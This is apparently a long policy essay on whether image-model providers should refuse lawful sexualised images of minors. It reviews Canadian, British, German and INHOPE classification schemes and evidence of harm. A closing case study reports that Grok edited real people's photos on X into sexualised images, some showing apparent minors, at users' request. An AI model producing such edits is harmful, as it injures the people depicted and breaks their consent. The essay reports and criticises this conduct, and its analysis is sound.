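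The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tipline for online child exploitation, thinks that companies and hotlines have relied far too heavily on criminal definitions. Its 2019 framework, summarised in *How We Are Failing Children*, starts from the interests of the child in the picture and that child's rights to dignity, privacy and protection from harm. Criminal definitions exist to decide whom the state may punish, and in the centre's view they are the wrong test for whether a picture should stay on a website, because the person in it suffers from its circulation whether or not anyone could be punished for it.

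The centre gives the example of a series of photographs that begins with a clothed child and progresses to sexual abuse. The first picture may be legal on its own, but to the victim it is a record of the abuse, and a host that deletes only the illegal pictures leaves that record online. A survivor quoted in the centre's later report asks that even the seemingly innocent images in such a series be removed.

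The framework calls these lawful pictures "harmful/abusive" and asks for the removal of three groups:

- all images associated with an abusive incident, including those that no criminal definition covers
- nude or partly nude images of children that somebody has made public, typically after stealing them or taking them secretly, if they appear in a sexualised context or with sexual comments
- images of children suffering physical abuse, torture or restraint

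These groups are not a lower step on a severity scale, because a picture in the first may look completely ordinary and one in the third may be extremely violent without being sexual. A picture belongs in the second group only if it meets two conditions, so a nude picture of a toddler in a private family album falls outside it.

The lower COPINE levels depended on the collector's interest in the picture. The Canadian framework also relies on facts that the picture doesn't show, but it uses what happened to the child and how other people are using the picture in public. These facts are easier to check and much more clearly connected to harm.

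The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *20 Years of Serving Canadians* (2022) describes the category more broadly than the centre had before. It includes images of a child "posed in a sexualized manner" and images showing partial nudity, and calls such material "awful but lawful". Sexualised posing is the part that a provider can apply directly to generated images, because it requires no knowledge of a real child's history. The privacy argument is also weakest for this part when the child is invented, because the picture invades nobody's privacy.

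### What happens to the notices

The centre applies its category through Project Arachnid, which searches the web for images and sends removal notices to the companies hosting them. Analysts at partner organisations help classify the images it finds, and the Finnish child-protection organisation Suojellaan Lapsia assesses images for both CSAM and harmful/abusive material. Automatic notices for the lawful category began in 2020 and had passed 1.5 million by September 2022. Companies can also use a separate hash list of these images for free.

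A notice about a lawful picture normally has no criminal law behind it, so the Canadian Centre for Child Protection relies on the host's own terms of service, which such pictures often break. In a case from January 2021, victims and parents complained about a website full of teenagers' pictures, many apparently copied from their social media profiles. The centre had processed 877 reports about the site by 19 January, but the images did not meet Canada's criminal definition. The site's administrator gave no meaningful answer. A company that had been masking the site's location eventually identified the site's host in Ontario, which gave the administrator 24 hours to take the site down. The pictures were gone by 27 January.

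That success depended on the goodwill of two companies, and it is hard to tell how typical it was. Across all the material Project Arachnid targeted, the median removal time was 24 hours, but a tenth of the items took 42 days or longer. For 48% of the media, companies had received an earlier notice. Removal took 56 days, presumably on average, for CSAM showing post-pubescent victims and 40 days for CSAM showing younger children. A few very slow hosts can push an average far above the median. The figures do not separate lawful images from illegal ones, so they don't measure how often companies comply when no criminal law requires it.

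The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that by 2025 Project Arachnid, then eight years old, had issued nearly 50 million removal notices. That number counts requests, and one picture can prompt many of them. The charity does not think voluntary action is enough. Its recommendations on both CSAM and harmful/abusive content asked governments to impose a duty of care on companies, with financial penalties for breaching it.

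Under the framework, companies should also act on notices from trusted hotlines "without subjectivity or unevenness". There is a good case for this, as the centre reports that some companies refuse to remove an image if the child shows any sign of physical maturity, and that others argue about notices or ignore them. But in the same document, the centre criticises companies for applying their terms of service without any real way to appeal. If companies defer to the hotline's judgment, a person whose lawful picture is removed by mistake will need some way to challenge the hotline.

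### The IWF's new category

The IWF reached a similar position in October 2025, when its staff began to grade some lawful images as "exploitative". In 2025 it assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the police database, and a significant proportion were not criminal or showed someone the assessors could not confirm was a child. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* defines the new category as material that depicts or implies the sexualisation or victimisation of a minor, even if it falls short of the legal threshold. In just over two months, assessors placed more than 72,000 images in this category, including some they had earlier marked as lawful.

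The definition covers three kinds of image. Some are sexualised but fall just short of being indecent. Others are ordinary pictures of a child who also appears in known or suspected exploitation imagery. In the rest, assessors are highly confident that the person is a child but cannot be certain. The problem in this last group is proof of age, and an image in it might be far more severe than one in the first.

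The first problem can arise in any picture an image model produces. The second arises only with a real child, so it concerns uploads and requests to depict an actual person. The third is unusual with generated people, because no investigation could confirm the age of somebody who does not exist. A provider that used a list of "exploitative" images to test its classifier would need to keep the three groups apart, or the test would count it as an error when the classifier missed facts that are not in the picture.

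The IWF developed the category for internal use but intends to share it with companies, which could then block the images. It expects this to protect victims and possibly allow earlier intervention against people who upload criminal material, but it has yet to report results from blocking lawful images.

### A German rule on posing

Germany sets a limit of this kind in media regulation. Its Interstate Treaty on the Protection of Minors in the Media bars online services from showing children or adolescents in unnaturally sexualised postures. The ban expressly includes virtual depictions and applies even if the child is clothed. Regulators can fine a service for breaking the rule even if nobody has committed a crime.

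The German limit needs the least adaptation for an image model. It concerns what the picture shows, covers adolescents as well as young children, and does not require a real victim. Its weak point is the word "unnaturally", which leaves a moderator to decide when a dancer's or gymnast's pose becomes sexual.

### Describing first and judging later

INHOPE, the network of hotlines, has tried to avoid choosing a single limit. Its Universal Classification Schema is a shared vocabulary for describing images, meant to keep its meaning when a hotline in one country passes a case to another. INHOPE announced the current version on 3 June 2025 in *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema*. It says the schema aligns differing national definitions and uses machine-readable labels, which should reduce how often analysts have to look at the same material. INHOPE supplies the schema on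 request.

This approach usefully separates the description of an image from the legal verdict. An analyst records the image's features once, and each country's rule is then applied to them. Suppose an image is photorealistic and wholly generated, the figure looks about 15, and the picture fits COPINE's "erotic posing" level, with no sexual activity and no focus on the genital or anal area. Under an English rule, it would be marked as possibly indecent and therefore possibly category C. A Canadian criminal-law rule would probably not cover it. It would meet none of INTERPOL's criteria, because the child is neither real nor prepubescent and the image shows no serious abuse, but the German rule on posing would probably cover it.

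A single severity number could not produce these four answers, because it would not show whether the child was real or how old she looked. A list of features is therefore a better starting point than a grade for a provider with customers in many countries. The list also makes mistakes easier to trace, because a reviewer can see whether a classifier misjudged the figure's age or the pose.

However, some legal tests, such as "indecent" in England and "lascivious" in the United States, cannot be reduced to a list of features. For those tests, a rule can at most flag images for a human to decide. Several of the features also require judgment, and an analyst who is unsure whether a pose is sexual will be just as unsure when ticking a box for it. The schema describes images but does not define which are acceptable, so a provider that adopts it must still choose which combinations of features its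 model will refuse.

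## Whether lawful sexualised images do harm

A provider needs a reason to refuse images that are lawful to make. The Canadian and British charities reason from their work with children who have been photographed, whereas an image model can produce a picture that shows no real person. Their conclusion may still be right for image models, but it requires further argument.

### Five premises

The argument for refusing lawful sexualised images runs as follows:

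1. Lawful sexualised images harm people.
2. The harm survives when an image model makes the image.
3. A provider may decline to make lawful things.
4. People and classifiers can apply the grades of a severity scale consistently.
5. The cost of wrong refusals is acceptable.

If all five premises hold, a provider has good grounds to refuse more than the law forbids and to use the grades to mark how much more. Premises 4 and 5 are empirical. Researchers can measure how often graders agree and how many harmless requests a filter stops, although someone still has to decide how many is too many. The first three premises depend on moral and legal arguments as well as evidence.

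Premise 1 is more plausible if it means that lawful sexualised images, as a class, cause harm often enough to matter. It is false if it means that every such image harms somebody, since a user could generate one and delete it unseen. An image could harm the dignity and privacy of the person it shows, be connected to recorded abuse, be used by offenders, or make a sexual interest in children seem normal.

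### Harm to the person shown

Sexual images can hurt the people in them, but most of the evidence about children concerns images that are already criminal. In an international survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of respondents said they constantly worried about being recognised by someone who had seen images of their abuse, and thirty respondents said this had happened to them.

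The effect of the photography is difficult to separate from the effect of the abuse. Quayle reviewed four substantial studies of children whom abusers had photographed, nearly all from before the internet, and found that they described broadly similar symptoms. But the children had also suffered other abuse, so the studies could not show which symptoms came from being photographed. Some of the distress was clearly about the pictures. One victim told the COPINE researchers that she was afraid whenever the post arrived, in case it brought photographs that her mother would see.

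Quayle also suggests that children may fear looking complicit because they are smiling in the pictures. If so, an image near the bottom of a severity scale could be especially hard to live with, because nothing in it shows that anybody forced the child. The harm to the person shown would then not rise consistently with the grade.

Research on adults is more relevant to lawful images, because many countries were slow to criminalise sexual pictures of adults made or shared without consent. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a 2021 study by McGlynn and others based on interviews with 75 people. The study describes harms well beyond immediate distress, including isolation, broken social lives and what the researchers called "existential threat". Interviews like these are good evidence of what the harm is like, but they provide little evidence of how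 often it happens.

If a child never learns that a stranger has sexualised her picture, an argument based only on felt distress cannot explain how it harms her. Cavedon (2026), in *Carnal Knowledge*, thinks American courts have missed the central issue by discussing CSAM in terms of harm and economics, and he looks to privacy and children's rights to justify a ban on viewing it. On a privacy view, somebody can wrong a child by using her picture sexually even if she never finds out. The same reasoning would cover a lawful sexualised picture of a real child, though with less force when the picture reveals less.

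The evidence for this kind of harm is therefore strong for explicit images of real people. For milder images of children who have not been abused, the argument for harm rests on a reasonable inference from the explicit images and on the moral claim about privacy.

### Sexualised child modelling

Canadian analysts have counted one kind of lawful sexualised image for years. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #23 for Status of Women in the 42nd Parliament*, Signy Arnason, the director of the Canadian tipline Cybertip.ca, defined "sexualised child modelling" for a parliamentary committee in 2016. She said it appears on sites that show fully or partly clothed children in deliberately and highly sexualised poses and that market nothing except the child. Most of these images fell outside Canada's criminal definition, which covered the most egregious ones.

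The tipline had analysed close to 50,000 such images in three years, including 20,000 in the latest year, 92% of which showed girls. About three-quarters of the children appeared not to have reached puberty, and analysts found a tenth of the images on adult pornography sites. These figures show that there was a large amount of this material and that people distributed it as sexual content. They cover only images that the public reported and the tipline examined, so they do not measure how much was online.

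Arnason said that the children were deliberately posed in a sexual manner 40% of the time, although her definition seems to require such a pose. The most likely explanation is that the tipline classified whole websites as well as single images, so ordinary pictures counted because of the gallery around them. A provider that borrowed the category would have to separate the images with a sexualised pose from those included only because of the surrounding gallery.

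Arnason also told the committee that tiplines around the world knew of numerous cases in which a child found in CSAM had first appeared in modelling pictures. This is the best evidence that lawful sexualised images are connected to recorded abuse. But she did not say how many children appeared on modelling sites in total, so her testimony does not show what proportion of them later appeared in criminal images.

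The connection could also be explained in two ways. The same exploiters may produce both kinds of picture, in which case a modelling picture is a warning sign that investigators should follow up, or the lawful pictures may increase demand for illegal ones, as Arnason argued. Only the second gives an image model much reason to refuse, because a picture of an invented child is not a sign that a real child is being exploited. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's summary of Cybertip.ca's research on abuse images is more cautious than the testimony. It calls for research into whether the sexual marketing of children increases demand, and suggests considering how exploitative modelling may be connected to CSAM.

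### What offenders do with images

According to Cybertip.ca (2016), offenders use CSAM for arousal, trade it, sell it, show it to children to make sexual contact with adults seem normal, and use it to keep an abused child silent. Only some of these uses depend on the image being a record of abuse. For example, an adult could use a lawful picture to persuade a child that sexual posing is ordinary.

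Offenders also use fabricated images to threaten children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites an analysis of reports of financial sexual extortion, in which offenders demand money from a child. Where analysts could identify the tactics, 11% of the reports involved fabricated sexual imagery of the victim. A fake picture works as a threat because other people might believe it or laugh at it. It may not need to be illegal, although a more explicit picture presumably makes a stronger threat.

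There is good evidence that offenders use images against children, but much weaker evidence that looking at images causes people to abuse children. In *The Perverse Law of Child Pornography*, Adler (2001) noted that an expert had told Congress that most child molesters possess pornography, but that some possess only the adult kind. She knew of no studies of how many people possess CSAM and never molest a child. Without that number, researchers cannot infer from the habits of convicted molesters how images affect the people who view them.

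Quayle warned that an image's severity is a poor guide to an offender's dangerousness. This also matters for premise 1, because a provider might assume that refusing high grades stops dangerous people and refusing low grades stops people who are partway to becoming dangerous. Her 2008 article mentioned a 2005 meta-analysis that linked sexual reoffending to deviant sexual interests and antisocial orientation, but nobody had yet confirmed that this applied to internet offenders.

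Some later evidence weakens the claim that the severity of the images people view is unrelated to the danger they pose. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Insoll and others of people who used CSAM on the dark web. Users who viewed such material more often, and those who viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek direct contact with children. But the respondents were anonymous and described their own behaviour, and the survey cannot show whether the images increased their interest in contact or whether people with a stronger interest sought out more extreme images. Because the respondents already used illegal material, the survey also provides very little evidence about people who look only at lawful images.

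Premise 1 does not require a link between severity and danger. A 14-year-old is harmed when a classmate circulates a sexualised picture of her, even if he never offends again.

### Whether images change attitudes

The broadest claim is that sexualised images of children lead viewers, or society as a whole, to regard children as sexual. Congress made such a finding when it extended the ban on CSAM in 1996, and Arnason told the Canadian committee that modelling sites have this effect. Neither the finding, as Adler quotes it, nor the testimony included measurements of people's attitudes before and after seeing the images.

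Ó Ciardha and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism. Research on CSAM offenders suggests that they tend to play down the harm rather than openly approve of abuse, and generated images make this easier because offenders can tell themselves that no child was involved. The mechanism is plausible, and online groups that share the belief could strengthen it. Yet Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending. They also cite a UK survey in which 40% of adults either thought AI-generated CSAM was legal or were unsure, but this shows confusion about the law rather than a change in sexual attitudes.

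Normalisation is thus the least proven of the four harms. It is also very hard to disprove, because a gradual change in how a society views children would be difficult to trace to one kind of picture.

### What remains when a model makes the image

The evidence so far comes mainly from camera photographs and from explicit images. Three kinds of generated image keep different parts of it.

| Kind of harm | Edited photograph of a real child | Generated child resembling no one | Real adult, without consent |
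|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity and privacy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Link to recorded abuse | If the child has been abused on camera, or an offender uses the edit to extort real images | No | No link to child abuse |
| Use by offenders | Extortion, bullying, grooming, arousal | Grooming, arousal | Extortion, harassment |
| Normalising sexual interest in children | Possible | Possible | No |

In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary clothed photographs of girls at their school into synthetic nudes, which then circulated in messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, classifies the harm under representation and dignity rather than psychology, because it lay in how the images depicted the girls to other people. Because the girls had never used the app, warnings and parental controls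 aimed at child users would not have helped them, but a refusal to generate the images would have.

The Almendralejo images were nudes, which many countries would treat as criminal, but the reason for the harm doesn't depend on nudity. An edit that left a girl clothed but sexualised her pose would also change how her classmates saw her, though probably to a lesser degree. In surveys that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children, and 84% of teenagers and young adults thought deepfake nudes harmed the people they showed. The 84% figure measures opinion rather than harm, but opinion matters here because much of the damage depends on what other young people think.

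Sexualised images of real adults made without their consent do the full injury to dignity and privacy. Fontana and colleagues studied images that the chatbot Grok made on the social network X and found that 22.7% of the people targeted were private individuals. Premises 1 and 2 both hold for nonconsensual images of adults, arguably with better direct evidence than for any lawful image of a child. But the reason to refuse them is still the lack of consent, whatever grade they would receive.

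A sexualised image of a generated child who resembles no one is the hard case. It invades nobody's privacy and is not part of any real child's history of abuse. The remaining possible harms are that someone will show the image to a child, that it will affect the viewer, and that it will affect general attitudes.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that real children are involved in the making of the model. In 2023 David Thiel, a Stanford researcher, found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. This is a strong complaint against the developers who used the data, but a weaker reason to refuse a particular picture, because the harm happened when somebody collected and used the abuse images, and refusing a request does not undo it. It also gives no reason to refuse if the provider trained its model on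 clean data. The organisation behind the dataset has since released a corrected version.

The same review notes that realistic generated images take up investigators' time, because police have to establish whether a picture shows a child who needs rescuing. Lawful images should also cause some of this work, though less than criminal ones. Somebody has to look at a doubtful picture before anyone knows whether it is lawful, as the IWF's experience with the British police database shows.

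A more practical argument for treating the invented child like a real one is that a provider usually can't confirm that a generated face belongs to nobody. The user may have described a neighbour's daughter, or the model may have reproduced somebody from its training data. If a policy allowed sexualised images of apparent minors provided they were fictional, some pictures of real children would get through, and the provider would have no reliable way to find them.

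Premise 2 is therefore well supported for real people of any age but only plausible for invented children, because the remaining harms are mostly those with the weakest evidence. A provider that refuses sexualised images of invented children is acting on precaution, which is easier to defend when people have little legitimate use for them. Much of the case for refusal then depends on premise 5.

### The claim that synthetic images could replace real ones

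Some people argue that refusing to make these images could itself cause harm. In 2018, before current image models existed, the philosophers Moen and Sterri suggested that sexual material made without any real child may not be harmful in itself, and that in some cases it could give people with a sexual interest in children an outlet that keeps them from offending. If they are right, a generated image could replace a photograph of abuse, and refusing the request would protect nobody.

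Some evidence supports the argument. A 2011 study of the Czech Republic by Diamond and others is one of a few population-level studies in which wider access to pornography, including CSAM, seemed to go with lower rates of sexual offending, including child abuse. These studies are natural experiments, which compare periods before and after a change the researchers didn't control. Policing, reporting and family life can change over the same years, so the fall in offending may have had other causes.

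Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite the dark-web survey by Insoll and others as evidence against displacement, because a substantial portion of users feared that their viewing would escalate their sexual behaviour. They also cite Christensen and others (2021), who argue that users of virtual images build up a tolerance and then look for something more extreme or real. The IWF has reported forum users discussing generated images as a deliberate "gateway" to the real thing for newcomers. An image model delivers unlimited material in private with nobody monitoring the effect, unlike the supervised supply of drugs that defenders of displacement often use as a comparison.

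These points are reasons for caution more than proof of harm. Users' fears about themselves don't show what they later did, and the survey was about real abuse images. Forum talk shows what some offenders intend. Much of the review's answer to Moen and Sterri concerns pictures of identifiable children and material more violent than any real collection. The answer is convincing about those, but it does not show that a mild picture of an invented child makes anyone more likely to offend.

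Both sides could be right. Suppose that easy access to generated images led 30 out of 1,000 users to give up real abuse material and led 20 others to start looking for it. National figures might show a small improvement, while the 20 would describe escalation in interviews. We can't tell from existing studies whether either number is realistic or which is larger.

The effect of lawful sexualised images is even harder to judge. For collectors who prefer pictures of clothed children, like most of the men in Howitt's small study, a lawful picture might well substitute for an illegal one. But the same preference would also make the lawful picture effective at sustaining their sexual interest in children.

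Given this uncertainty, the review's most reasonable suggestion is the limited one that carefully controlled synthetic material might help some people avoid offending, subject to strict ethical scrutiny and evidence. The material could not depict real children or draw on representations of them. A clinic that tested this would know who its patients were and could stop if they got worse. A company serving the general public could do neither, so even if the displacement argument were somewhat true, the company would have little reason to supply the images.

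### Searching ordinary pictures for sexual meaning

Deciding whether a picture of a child is sexual requires someone to examine it for sexual meaning. Amy Adler, a law professor at New York University, argues that American law has in this way taught judges, jurors and the public to look at children as a paedophile would, and so spreads the way of seeing that it was meant to stop. Her objection is also a problem for anyone who grades images.

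The wording of the law supports her. Many American courts consider whether the setting is sexually suggestive, whether the pose or clothing is unnatural for the child's age, and whether the picture is designed to arouse the viewer. The last factor encourages a court to imagine how a viewer who is sexually interested in children would react. In *United States v. Knox*, a case about videotapes of clothed girls, campaigners urged the Supreme Court to view images of girls in playgrounds, schools and swimming pools as a paedophile would. When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges noted that most scenes took place where children are normally found, and treated this as one sign that the tapes were criminal.

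Adler noticed the effect in herself. In 1999 Calvin Klein withdrew an underwear advertisement showing small boys after critics called it child pornography, although a photography curator thought it a "very ordinary image". Adler had seen the picture before the controversy, and when she looked at it again she realised she was checking it for the details the critics had described. She does not believe people would have looked at it that way thirty years earlier.

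Adler's wider claim, which draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, is that constant discussion of children as possible sexual victims keeps the idea of the sexual child in people's minds. She also suggests that the prohibition may make the forbidden images more exciting. She doesn't test either idea directly. She starts from the observation that the law and public alarm about child abuse grew over the same period, but this would also happen if legislators were responding to a problem that people had begun to notice. She accepts that this explanation is at least partly true, and that the law's benefits might outweigh the harms she describes.

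The objection is partly weaker for image models, because a classifier has no everyday view of children that the work could change. When a user explicitly asks for a child in a sexualised pose, the sexual meaning is in the request, so nobody has to look for it. But people write the policy, label example images and review doubtful cases, and for them the work is much as Adler describes. It can also affect parents. If a mother asks a model to brighten a beach photograph of her child and receives a warning about sexual content, the provider has introduced a sexual reading that she had not considered.

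A provider can reduce this problem by basing its rule on what the image shows. A rule based on how a collector might respond has no natural limit, because collectors respond to swimming lessons and clothing catalogues. Even the US Attorney General's commission on pornography, which noted in 1986 that paedophiles collect underwear advertisements, concluded that there was little anyone could do about it. A rule based on whether the image has a sexualised pose or focuses on the genital area still requires somebody to look, but they can stop once they have checked for those features. Adler's argument is therefore a good reason to leave the four lowest COPINE levels out of an output policy, but a much weaker reason to generate pictures that fit the descriptions of levels 5 and 6.

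### What a provider may decline to make

American law gives premise 3 considerable support. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editorial control. Under this approach, a platform that refuses content is exercising its own constitutional right. Mei discusses social media platforms, many of which now include generative AI, but a court could distinguish an image model's output policy from a decision about other people's posts. It is still hard to imagine an American court ordering a company to generate sexualised pictures of apparent minors.

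Mei is unhappy with this line of cases because the same principle prevents governments from making platforms behave better. She argues that much harmful AI-generated content is protected speech and that laws ordering platforms to remove it are likely to fail. If she is right, providers' own policies will largely determine whether lawful sexualised images get made in the United States.

A refusal can be legal and still unwise, and freedom of expression matters even when no government is involved. Higonnet (2009), in *Pretty Babies*, warned that art and the law were "on a collision course" over pictures of children. She opened with a New South Wales judge's ruling in December 2008 that a sexual cartoon parody of *The Simpsons* was child pornography. Artists have serious reasons to depict childhood, including its sexual dangers, and a nervous moderator may recognise those reasons no better than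 a court does.

A refusal by one company leaves an artist free to use another model, a camera or a pencil, whereas a criminal ban can send her to prison. That difference shrinks if all the large providers adopt the same scale and cut-off. A shared standard would make refusals more consistent, but it would also leave artists fewer alternatives when the standard was wrong.

Still, a company whose image model generates a sexualised image of an apparent minor has made that image, whereas a website hosting a photograph only carries somebody else's picture. The company may reasonably refuse to make such images, even if nobody can prove that a particular one would injure anyone. This reason for refusing is strongest when a user asks for a new picture with a sexualised pose. It is weaker when a photographer uploads her own lawful portrait and asks for a change of background, because the picture already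 exists and the company would add nothing sexual to it.

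## Sexualised edits of real people's photographs by Grok

In late December 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began adding sexual content to ordinary photographs of real people, in public and on a very large scale. xAI belongs to the same group as the social network X. X users can mention Grok's account in a post, and it replies with text or a picture. These replies are public by default, whereas a standalone chatbot normally shows its output only to the person using it.

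### How the edits spread

xAI had introduced a mode for adult content on Grok's own website in August 2025. On X, requests to undress people increased through December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit. On 29 December X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* recounts.

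Users could ask Grok to edit a picture that somebody else had posted. For *Grok Unleashed*, an earlier AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies to other posts, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for a picture. Some teenagers had posted photographs of themselves with a harmless request, and other users then replied asking for sexualised versions.

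The typical sexualised edit replaced a person's clothes with a bikini or underwear. A photograph of an adult in a bikini is lawful in most countries, so the objection to such an edit is the lack of consent. Laws on intimate images often focus on "sexually explicit" content, so they miss these edits. AI Forensics adds that these laws miss edits that remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

A picture of a child in swimwear can also be legal under English and American law. Some of Grok's output was much closer to the legal limits or beyond them. Bouchaud found images of apparent minors in transparent clothing, AI-generated images of children who looked younger than five, and at least one sexually explicit edit.

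### Three counts

Bouchaud's best-known figure comes from a separate set of 20,000 images that Grok generated in the same eight days for about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used Gemini, a Google model, to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Gemini classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

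Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. A sample of that size can confirm that the share was around half, but it is too small to test Gemini's estimate that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, because it would contain only about two such images.

The 2% includes children in ordinary clothes and people who look exactly 18, so it is also not the share of sexualised minors. Bouchaud went through these images, which must have numbered about 400, and found 30 (0.15% of the whole set) that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

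The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group, published a larger estimate on 22 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days and classified them with AI assistance, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, and scaled this up to about 3 million. It thought that 101 of them probably showed children, and estimated a total of about 23,000 such images (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

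The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women.

### How much depends on the definition

Most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes from whom the two groups counted, not from what they considered sexual. The newspaper counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. According to The Independent, CCDH's figure for women was almost two million, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million.

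The definitions matter more for estimating how many images did harm, because neither Bouchaud's nor CCDH's takes account of consent, or of whether the picture began as a real person's photograph. Bouchaud's category depends only on clothing, so it includes a holiday picture that a woman asked Grok to edit for herself but excludes a fully clothed woman in a sexual pose. CCDH's category covered sexual poses as well as underwear and swimwear, but only in photorealistic images. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk reposted generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. The picture of Musk would probably count under either definition, although he obviously didn't object to it.

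The estimate for children is much less certain than the overall total. Each image in CCDH's sample represents about 230 on X, so misjudging one person's age changes the estimate by about 230, and machines estimate age poorly for people near 18. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Applying Bouchaud's rate of 0.15% to all 4.6 million images would give about 7,000. The gap shows how much the estimate depends on the method, but it doesn't prove either study wrong, because they covered different dates and used different tests.

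Some later accounts also misstate what the figure counts. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. But CCDH had estimated the number of sexualised images that appeared to depict children. That category includes swimwear, so it will contain many pictures that no court would call CSAM. Nobody can work out from the published totals how many of the images were illegal.

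### What X and xAI did

On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 years old, and called the images a failure in safeguards. A chatbot will write an apology if a user asks for one, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's managers knew or accepted.

On 3 January, Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This set the limit at illegality and made users responsible for staying within it. X's safety team also issued a statement. As Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* points out, that statement focused on CSAM, although many countries had also banned synthetic intimate images of adults made without consent.

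On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers but did not change which edits they could request. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics. Liz Kendall, the UK's Technology Secretary, called it an insult that Grok would still make such images for anyone willing to pay, in a statement carried by NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

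On 14 January, X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, and limited at least part of it to places where such images are illegal. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had already fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, so the announced block can't explain the whole drop. X may have changed the system before the announcement, and the limit to subscribers had changed who was making requests.

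AI Forensics reported that on 20 January people could still use Grok to sexualise images of individuals. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok generated sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

### When the user's location decides

A refusal tied to local law depends on where the user appears to be, but the woman in the photograph may live somewhere else. If her country bans these edits and the user's country does not, the rule allows the image. She and people she knows can then see it on X, unless X also hides it in her country.

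The law may also change while a provider is applying it. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, explained on 3 February that British law already banned sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one. Creating or requesting such an image would become an offence only on 6 February. For about three weeks after X's announcement, a provider that did only what this law required could have made an intimate image of an adult for a British user in private, as long as it did not publish it. This mattered little on X, where Grok published its pictures as it made them, but it would have mattered for a private app.

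A service that blocks users in a country can also put itself beyond the reach of that country's regulator. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explained that Ofcom can start the process for a court order against a site only while the site is breaching its duties (Griffiths, 2026). Such an order could block the site in the UK or cut off its payments. A site that blocks British users is no longer in breach, even if it could easily reopen to them. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for orders in advance.

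### Investigations without a decision

Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X did enough to protect people in the UK from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. It had reached no finding as of its latest update on 14 October. Ofcom also planned a "behavioural audit" for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

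Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that Ofcom narrowed the case in October. It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, but X corrected this, so the case no longer covers X's duties to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond.

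Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. When a chatbot makes an image without searching the internet, the Online Safety Act covers the image only if it is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. For pornographic images, the duty is to check users' ages. The same company group can therefore have a legal duty over an image on X but not over an identical image made in its Grok app.

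The UK's Information Commissioner opened a separate investigation on 3 February into whether X and xAI had used personal data lawfully and had built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data whatever she is wearing, so data protection law could cover the bikini edits that laws on intimate images leave out.

The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January and had not announced a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about the case. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. These risks include gender-based violence and harm to fundamental rights as well as illegal content, so the Commission does not have to prove that every image was a crime. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok as a risk.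 French authorities had begun an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok ten days later.

In the United States, California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January. Private plaintiffs have since alleged that the company failed to install "industry-standard guardrails" and trained Grok on CSAM. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It defines such images by nudity and sexual conduct, so most bikini edits would fall outside it.

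### Europe's ban on nudification tools

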